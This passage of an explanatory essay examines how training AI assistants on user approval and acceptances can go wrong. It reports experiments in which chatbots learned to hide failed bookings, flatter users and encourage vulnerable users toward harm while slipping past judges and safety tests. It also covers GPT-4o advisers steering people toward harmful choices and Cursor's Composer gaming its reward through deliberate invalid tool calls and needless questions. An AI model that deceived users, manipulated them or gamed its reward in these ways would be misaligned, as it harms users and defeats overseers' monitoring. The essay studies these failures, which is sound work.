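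On this view, the choices in the email study resemble the MovieLens guesses more than clicks in a log, because in both cases people gave their opinion of a specific item. The assistant's settings page could therefore show the manager six emails from last week and ask which ones she would have liked help with, instead of asking whether deadlines or effort matter more. The assistant could then work out the weights from her choices, as the researchers did, and she would know that she had supplied the answers.

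Choices between specific items also have limits. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) favours methods that ask people directly about their priorities, which is nearly the opposite of what the email study recommends. The two recommendations conflict less if priorities are about what someone values rather than what caused her past choices. The manager may be wrong that urgency explains her requests for drafts and still be right that she wants to write personally to anyone who has lost a job. If she has never had to send such an email, no record of her behaviour could show that preference.

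People can also use words to correct a misleading record of their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who keeps emptying the bowl, so more data on his eating would only make the host more confident about refilling it. The guest could solve the problem by asking the host to take the bowl away.

Since so few people answer questions, a developer would have to choose carefully when to ask. The MovieLens results suggest asking about items with little data, because the models matched the members on old films with many ratings. The manager's past edits may be enough for the weekly update she has sent forty times, but when she first writes to a regulator, the assistant has little relevant data and a question could be worth the interruption.

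## Experiments on training for approval and on whether people notice being steered

In the experiments on emails, chatbot answers and films, no system received a reward based on what participants chose. An assistant trained on acceptances does receive such a reward, and in the two-round example it could earn more reward by getting the manager used to style A than by giving her the style she preferred. Researchers have used simulated users to test whether training produces strategies that exploit users, and real people to test whether they notice when an AI adviser is steering them.

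### Training a chatbot to please its users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. They then repeated a short cycle:

1. The current model talks to thousands of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies.
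3. The researchers keep the conversations with especially high ratings as thumbs-up examples and those with especially low ratings as thumbs-down examples.
4. Training makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The new model then starts the next round.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad. It does not require pairs of replies to the same message, which users of a real product seldom see. A log of accepted and dismissed drafts would suit the method as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

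Each round uses conversations with the latest version of the model. Researchers call this on-policy data, and it lets small changes build up. If a slightly more flattering reply happens to do well in one round, the next round starts from a model that flatters slightly more often.

There were four kinds of simulated users. Some told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. Some asked for advice about trying a harmful activity for the first time, such as smoking. Others asked political questions in a way that revealed their opinions, and the rest wanted to book a ticket.

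When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds, and it became more extreme as training went on. The therapy chatbot encouraged people to give in to temptation. The advice chatbot left out the risks. The political chatbot became extremely sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth or their interests, and endorsed even the most extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama, changed in similar ways.

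These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models did not need to plan ahead. The models exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length, so this result is weak evidence of what better methods would do.

### The failed booking

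In the booking conversations, the user asks for a ticket and the chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees the chatbot's messages but not the tool or its error. The user tends to give a low rating if the chatbot reports the problem, but has no reason to be displeased if it says the ticket is booked.

After training, the chatbot largely stopped mentioning errors. Instead, it sometimes said the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if it had never called the tool.

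Even a careful user would have given the same rating, because she gave it before she had any way of finding out. The project manager could be in this position too. Suppose she asks her assistant to put the latest sales figures into a draft, but the assistant can't open the file. If it tells her, she dismisses the draft and does the job herself. But if it uses last quarter's figures and says they are current, she may well accept the draft. An assistant rewarded for acceptances would then get more reward for the false statement than for admitting the problem.

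### Two users in a hundred

It is less believable that everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Most gave high ratings when the chatbot gave sound advice, and a minority did so when it encouraged drug use. The chatbot could see a description of each user, which presented those in the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

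The chatbot learned to recognise vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also targeted vulnerable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible, so it could learn from other cues.

Some invented numbers show why so small a group is enough.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from the vulnerable 2% | Thumbs-up overall |
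|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 70% | 20% | 69.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 20% | 80% | 21.2% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 70% | 80% | 70.2% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, so training would quickly eliminate it. Encouraging only the vulnerable users doesn't lower ratings among the other 98%, so training doesn't discourage it. The developer would see satisfaction rise by 1.2 points and might well take this for an ordinary improvement.

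### Safety data, filters and tests

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed two public collections of such examples into every round of training, and in some runs these made up three-quarters of the data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, even if the user had liked it. For this filter, they tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a strict five-point scale. Another version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

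In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because the judge caught that lie. The chatbot learned a different kind of deception, discouraging users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users who give up the trip don't ask what happened to the ticket. The judge often let these conversations through because a question about the weather looks harmless. Williams and colleagues consider this behaviour harder to detect than the lie, which the traveller would probably have discovered eventually.

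The therapy and political results are more surprising. The judge did remove most of the harmful conversations in those experiments, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that the judge had let through.

Standard tests mostly missed the harmful behaviour. The researchers ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and training often made no difference to the scores. The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. The test questions were general and lacked the personal background that marked a user as vulnerable, so they never triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the therapy chatbot harmful, so a developer who relied on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the data had worked.

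Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a therapy chatbot to think before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### From thumbs to acceptances

The users in these experiments were simulated, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were explicit feedback. In three of the four settings, the researchers used the same Llama model they were training to supply the ratings, so it may have partly learned to please Llama. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting was unrealistic, because its users always had a good experience when they did the harmful thing. We therefore can't tell from the study how many real users would reward harmful replies, or how quickly a commercial assistant would learn to give them.

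Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human annotators' judgements led models to mislead annotators about whether answers and computer programs were correct. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users.

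Related research makes it less likely that the result depends on one training set-up. In *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an assistant trained on conversations with simulated users became more dishonest when 10% of those users were biased. *Alignment Tampering*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a similar weakness in training on pairwise comparisons. The model writes the replies that people compare, and each comparison records which reply people preferred but not why. If a model's biased replies are also its best-written ones, people may choose them for the writing, and training will strengthen the bias.

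This weakness also applies to implicit feedback, because an acceptance doesn't record a reason either. The booking result applies too, because it requires only that users respond before they can see what the system did. The 2% result may be even worse for an assistant that keeps an inferred profile, because the therapy chatbot had a short description of each user, whereas an email assistant might know that on Friday afternoons the manager accepts drafts without reading them.

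Flattery probably matters less. A thumbs-up can reward a reply for making someone feel good, but the manager accepts a draft in order to send it, and compliments to her won't help with that. After accepting it, she may also rewrite the draft, send a correction the next day or stop using the assistant, and a developer who waits for these events can take back some of the reward for a false statement. The simulated users gave their ratings within two turns, before they could have discovered a false statement by, for example, going to the airport.

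Penalising overrides could make the assistant more honest or less. If the manager overrides the assistant when she finds the old sales figures, training rightly penalises the false statement. But if she also takes over whenever the assistant admits that it can't open a file, training also penalises the admission. Which penalty is larger depends on how often she finds the mistakes, and the earlier results on approvals and alerts give little reason to expect that she finds most of them.

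These training experiments support the claim that rewarding approval can teach a model to deceive. None of them involved users who changed over time, so the claim that a model would learn to reshape its users' preferences, as in the two-round example, still rests mainly on theory and simulated recommenders.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

A system that learned to steer people would do little damage if they noticed the steering and ignored it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people. Each participant considered three decisions, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop) or about personal problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work). For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful,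 such as a cheap device with an expensive subscription or a plan to avoid the friend.

Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The adviser was always GPT-4o, with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral version was told to help. The second had a hidden aim, expressed as a score of 100 points if the participant ended up favouring a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt. All three had the participant's answers to a personality questionnaire.

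| Decisions | Adviser | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned a possible hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Personal | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
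| Personal | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Personal | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

*PNAS* published a later version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), that version puts the odds of preferring an inferior option at roughly five to eight times those with the neutral adviser. The largest differences were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. The earlier version's abstract gives different values, 62.3% and 35.8%, for the first two purchase figures in the table's harmful column, which would reduce the gap between hidden aim and neutral from 33 points to under 27.

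Helpfulness ratings gave only a little information about whether an adviser had a hidden aim. If one adviser in ten had a hidden aim, a participant's calling an adviser helpful would lower the chance that it had one from 10% to 9.0% for purchases and to 9.9% for personal problems. For purchases, a participant's saying that the adviser was not helpful would be stronger evidence, but few said so. The reported percentages imply groups of 37 to 41 people, so only about five of the 38 who consulted the simpler hidden-aim adviser about purchases did not find it helpful, compared with one of 40 for the neutral adviser.

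The tactics did not reliably increase the harm, and they seem to have made participants like the adviser less and suspect it more. So a developer who looks for charm, guilt or false urgency in transcripts could miss an adviser that recommends the wrong thing without using them. Nobody asked participants directly whether the adviser had hidden motives, though, and some may have had doubts they didn't write down.

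The decisions were also imaginary, and people may take less care over a fitness tracker they will never buy. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. Participants earned more if they chose well, though identifying the cheaper fund took some effort (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who were paid if they succeeded, had significantly less influence.

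Expertise did not protect people either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians worked on cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one telling it to guide them towards the correct decisions and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the helpful instructions and 49% of the time with the harmful ones. With the harmful instructions, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

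In all these studies, the researchers told the AI what to aim for. The studies show what happens once a system has a hidden aim, while the simulated training shows one way a system could acquire something like it. Neither kind of experiment involved training an assistant on real people's behaviour and then measuring whether it steered them.

### Choices that came from the assistant

An AI agent can steer people without a harmful aim. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom*, 2026) asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four points in the analysis, two methods were defensible, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that method. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips, and they chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the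 time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

This is a serious problem for a system that learns from acceptances. If the session log showed a specialist repeatedly accepting one method, the obvious inference would be that she prefers it. But in most cases she would have accepted the other method if the coin had landed differently. The inferred profile would then describe the agent's lean, and she might agree with it when she saw it.

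Ordinary writing tools can have a similar effect. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on research in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues, often without their noticing. The manager's email assistant also suggests words, so it may influence the manager's opinions too.

### When people prefer the worse adviser

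People in Sabour and colleagues' study liked the harmful advisers slightly less than the neutral one, but in other experiments people have liked the more harmful system better.

In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people consult either a sycophantic AI model or a less flattering one about a conflict with someone else. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. The effect extended to people who might not seem especially vulnerable.

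Training on ratings or return visits would therefore have favoured the model that left people less willing to reconcile. Return visits are a form of implicit feedback, so replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with behavioural signals would not have solved this problem.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found the same pattern with beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants whom the AI had argued into the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those it had argued out of it, and they reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the change in belief, and instructing the AI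 to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A developer relying on participants' ratings alone would have favoured the misleading version that argued for the theory.

High trust doesn't prove that a system has influenced anyone, either. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the groups. A rise in satisfaction could therefore accompany harmful influence, good advice or no influence at all.

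### Covert and open persuasion

The largest field experiment gives little support to the idea that hidden influence is especially powerful because people so rarely notice it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

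Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the open conversation was all about the policy, while someone who mostly asked the covert chatbot for recipes and spreadsheet formulas would have seen few of its arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. That reasoning is weaker for an assistant whose job is to help with the decision it might steer. Sabour and colleagues' participants had come for advice on the same decisions the adviser was steering, and the manager's assistant has a chance to influence every email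 she writes.

Other experiments changed what people knew while keeping the conversations otherwise similar. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, about two points less than with the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did weaken when the AI was instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned counterarguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people and with elite debaters, including four world champions, and likewise attributes the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it supplied and how fast. In Greubel and colleagues' study, investors followed the chatbot just as much when they knew that it came from a bank with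 an interest in their choice.

So influence can be strong without being secret, but openness can still weaken it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested conversations about 60 British policy issues. A simple label made little difference, but a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and showed its exact instructions reduced persuasion on every issue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 people, that even a short general warning helped protect against persuasion.

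A general warning protected people discussing politics, but a specific conflict of interest had no effect on investors. Perhaps people who already hold a political opinion can rely on it when they distrust a chatbot, while someone who can't tell which fund is cheaper has no such opinion to rely on. The manager would be in the investor's position if the assistant knew more than she did about the subject of an email.

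The strength of an influence is also a poor measure of how wrong it is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion by open reasons from manipulation by deception, much as Susser and colleagues do. By that standard, a hidden campaign that moves opinion by 1 point is objectionable, while a conversation that openly moves it by 21 points may be acceptable. Lai and colleagues' warning about manipulating trust would then apply to hidden learning even where its effects are small. But a developer could not make a strong influence safe just by announcing it.

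### What could raise the alarm

Companies often judge an assistant by how satisfied its users are. If they also train it on satisfaction, successful training will raise satisfaction whether the assistant has become more helpful or has learned to hide its failed bookings. Acceptances have the same defect when they are used both as the reward and as evidence that the assistant is working well.

Sabour and colleagues and the researchers in the physicians' study detected steering by deciding in advance which options were harmful, then comparing people's choices with those of people who received honest advice. A developer can do this for bookings, where a ticket either exists or doesn't, but not for the style of a summary, where nobody knows the right answer.

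Herdagdelen and colleagues' method of random assignment works even then. A developer could make the assistant favour long summaries for a random half of managers and short ones for the rest. If each half came to accept mostly what its assistant favoured, the acceptances would reflect the assistant's influence more than the managers' own preferences. The developer would have to tell users that it runs such trials, since otherwise the test would itself secretly influence them.

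## Coding assistants in use that learn from accepted and rejected suggestions

Makers of programming tools routinely train assistants on real people's behaviour, which the experiments on steering did not do. A code editor shows suggested code in grey, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key, usually Tab, or rejects it by continuing to type. In one set of records from GitHub Copilot, programmers saw about 100 suggestions an hour, whereas an email assistant might need months to collect that many reactions from one manager.

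### Predicting acceptance and hiding the rest

The older method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a much smaller model, which predicts whether the programmer will accept a suggestion and hides those unlikely to be accepted. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a filter of this kind that Parth Thakkar found in Copilot in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion.

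Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where such a threshold should be. Every suggestion takes time to read, and the programmer may also have to wait for it. If she accepts it, she saves the difference between writing the code herself and editing the suggestion. Showing it therefore saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above

(reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

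If a suggestion takes one second to arrive and three seconds to read, and replaces 30 seconds of writing with 10 seconds of editing, the threshold is 4/20, or 20%. For a single word that takes one second to read and would take two to type, with no wait or editing, the threshold is 1/2, or 50%.

The researchers could not apply this formula directly because the times were too hard to predict. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to respond to a suggestion, hardly better than always guessing the median. Methods that infer preference strength from response times also need such a prediction for each new suggestion, so they would have the same problem here.

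Mozannar and colleagues therefore used the chance of acceptance alone. Their data came from 535 consenting Microsoft employees who wrote Python with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Over two weeks, these programmers saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523. A model trained on some of the programmers predicted the decisions of others with 81% accuracy, but always predicting rejection would have been almost as accurate. A better measure is how often the model scored an accepted suggestion higher than a rejected one, which it did 78% of the time.

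The filter could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. A stricter setting would have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. Programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions in the test data, so the stricter setting would have hidden about one in five of the suggestions they accepted, and the milder one about one in seventeen.

A filter in use also makes some of its mistakes hard to detect, because the log does not record whether the programmer would have accepted a hidden suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden suggestions, which would recover some of this information.

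### What the programmer was doing

The log records a rejection even if the programmer never read the suggestion. To find out how much this matters, the researchers used an earlier study in which 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve states. A model using only the log predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy, and adding the programmer's label raised this to 84%. The programmers chose the labels afterwards, when they could know what they had done, so a system guessing their state at the time would probably gain less. Still, the large difference suggests that many rejections depend on what the programmer is doing as well as on the suggested code.

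Distraction is probably not random, so averaging over many suggestions is unlikely to remove its effect. If programmers tend to think hardest at the start of a function, they will reject many suggestions there regardless of quality, and a model trained on those rejections will learn that such suggestions are bad.

Another problem with using predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions is that it favours short ones. Suppose each line of a five-line function has an independent 90% chance of being right. The whole function then has only a 59% chance of being right. A system that maximises acceptance would offer one line at a time, even if the programmer would rather have the whole function.

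Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems with known solutions. For each, they cut the correct solution off at every possible point and used their model to score the resulting pieces. When the model was given only the description of the problem, it did not score short pieces higher. When it was also given the first line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring piece was in the shortest fifth for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token, such as the word "return". The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected to show, so some of this bias may have come from Copilot.

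### How GitHub trains and chooses its models now

GitHub now trains its own models for a Copilot feature called next edit suggestions, which predicts the programmer's next change to existing code. It first trained a model on finished changes that programmers had submitted for review. These records leave out abandoned attempts and contain almost no cases where the right action was to do nothing, and the resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub then trained on recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company.

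GitHub then used reinforcement learning, with the reward coming from a large reasoning model rather than from programmers' clicks. The reasoning model scored each suggestion against written criteria, which staff revised as they found new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub used acceptance rates later, when deciding which model to release. Its engineers tried each candidate in their own work, and the most promising ones handled a small share of real requests. GitHub compared how often programmers accepted each model's suggestions, how often they hid them, and how quickly the suggestions arrived.

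The first three columns of figures below come from GitHub and compare each release with the model it replaced. The last column multiplies the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate, assuming both are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
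| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The acceptance rate rose most in November, when programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. The May and November models mainly removed suggestions that nobody wanted. This may well have been an improvement, since programmers had complained about getting too many, but a rising acceptance rate does not mean the tool is doing more of their work.

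GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, and over one summer it tested nearly thirty without finding a replacement for the May model. Choosing among candidates this way resembles the repeated selection that Krueger and colleagues simulated, which can favour models that change their users. There is no evidence that any of GitHub's candidates did this, and its other tests make it less likely that such a model would be chosen on acceptances alone.

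### A reward for keeping quiet

The code editor Cursor uses acceptance of its suggestions directly as a reward. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The company says the core of the app has not changed (Ehsan, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, 2026).

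Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and offers to do it. Instead of adding a filter, Jackson and colleagues trained the model itself to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

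When p = 0.4, the average reward is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. Showing the suggestion is better than silence, so training makes the model more likely to show it. When p = 0.2, the average is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, and silence is better. Showing the suggestion and staying silent are equally good at p = 0.25, so a model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when acceptance is at least 25% likely, without having to calculate p explicitly.

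The 25% threshold reflects the developer's judgement that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. If interruptions bothered programmers more, the developer could raise the threshold to 40% by setting the rewards at 0.6 and −0.4. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size, which could reduce the bias towards short suggestions, and for the chance to move to another part of the code and suggest more there.

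The training method, a policy gradient, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model varies its behaviour at random. It estimates how a small change would affect the current model, so its calculation is valid only for on-policy data, meaning data generated by that model. For example, if an update makes the model offer to rename variables, which it used to do only rarely, yesterday's log contains few such offers and provides little evidence of whether programmers like them. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step.

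Each cycle of releasing a version of the model and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so a programmer might work with several versions in one day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. So most of the measured benefit was fewer interruptions, which the reward for silence was designed to achieve.

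### Learning from the response to a whole edit

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A programmer describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In 2026, Cursor began training it on users' responses too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests whether the new version has become worse in some unexpected way. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users, as often as every five hours.

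Cursor tested the approach on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on real users. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether an edit remains is a better measure than whether the user accepts it, because a user can accept an edit and then remove it.

The gains are small, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. If the drop in complaints is relative, a rate of 10 complaints per 100 requests would fall to 9.7. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which could explain some of that drop. If the reward was based on the same two signals, their improvement is only weak evidence that the code was better.

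### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to get around its reward. Both cases are reward hacking, and both involved avoiding a penalty.

Composer needs to make tool calls, which are instructions to do something such as open a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received no reward or penalty for it. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0.

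Tab stays silent when p = 0.2 because zero is the best score it can get, and Composer made broken calls for the same reason. Cursor wanted the silence but not the broken calls, so it fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they first noticed the problem.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. The problem was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually discouraged it from asking more. Without a correction, Composer would have edited code less and less. Cursor caught this through its own monitoring and changed the reward.

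The correction also carries a risk, because a model penalized too heavily for asking questions will guess what an ambiguous request means. The developer has to decide how often a good assistant would ask, since that can't be determined from the reward.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with". Cheating in a simulated environment just raises the score, whereas real users object when their work isn't done, so each attempt becomes something like a bug report.

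In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and try tricks there to earn more reward. Training on real sessions avoids the mismatch between simulation and real use.

But Composer's history only partly supports the claim. Both hacks developed while real users were supplying the feedback. Some of the needless questions must have annoyed users, but their reactions did not lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour. Cursor's staff stopped it because they were monitoring the model. A hack that affected something they weren't monitoring could have lasted much longer.

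Cursor's argument is strongest for failures that users notice quickly. If a button doesn't work or a program won't start, the user complains or removes the edit. Most interactions with Composer are short enough that this feedback arrives within an hour.

Other faults stay hidden for longer. Code may work in every case the programmer tries and still let an attacker read the customer database. It may also hide an error message, so that the program appears to run while losing data. The programmer keeps such an edit because she hasn't found the fault, and the assistant then treats the fact that she kept it as evidence that the edit was good.

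Suppose Composer can't make a payment function work. It can leave the error visible, in which case 80% of users reject the edit, or write code that suppresses the error, which 10% of users discover and reject before Cursor calculates the reward. If accepted edits get a reward of 1 and rejected edits get −1, the average reward is −0.6 for leaving the error visible and 0.8 for suppressing it. Hiding a failure gets a higher average reward whenever the share of users who discover it in time is smaller than the share who would reject a visible failure. The simulated booking chatbot learned to hide failures under similar conditions. There is no public evidence that Composer did, but user feedback alone would not have prevented it.

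A developer also cannot assume that programmers check carefully. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, fewer than one in seven paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

Longer tasks could make the problem better or worse. Cursor expects agents to work in the background for hours, with users responding less often but judging a finished result. That should expose faults that only appear when the parts run together, but one judgement will then cover hundreds of actions. Cursor notes in its account of Composer 2.5, a later version, that one call to a nonexistent tool barely affects the final reward if hundreds of other calls succeed. Its engineers therefore insert a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and train the model to behave there as it would with the hint. This works when an error message marks the mistake, but an insecure line of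 code usually produces none.

### Acceptance and value

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022) surveyed Copilot users and matched their answers to usage records. The share of suggestions that users accepted predicted their sense of productivity better than measures of how much accepted code survived, even though survival seems closer to the code's usefulness. So acceptance does reflect something that programmers value, but their sense of productivity could come from a quick stream of plausible code.

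Programmers also accept code before judging it. In the study of 21 programmers, one of the twelve states was accepting a suggestion to check later. This can be sensible, because code is often easier to check by running it, but the acceptance then shows only that the programmer thought the suggestion was worth a closer look. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores any benefit from suggestions that programmers reject.

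Direct measurements of productivity have given very different results. Mozannar and colleagues cite a GitHub experiment in which 95 programmers wrote a web server, and Copilot cut the time by up to half. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on large projects they already knew well. Each of 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers mostly used Cursor when AI was allowed. They took 19% longer on tasks that allowed AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

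AI models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is weak evidence about current tools. The mistaken belief is more relevant here, because if people can feel faster while working more slowly, a signal that tracks their feelings can rise while their productivity falls.

The published results for next edit suggestions, Tab and Composer all come from the companies that sell them, and none measures time saved or faults found later. A company could measure both by switching suggestions off for a random share of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues tested their own filter only on old records, and they say it would take a study with users to show whether it makes programmers more productive.

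### What programmers are told

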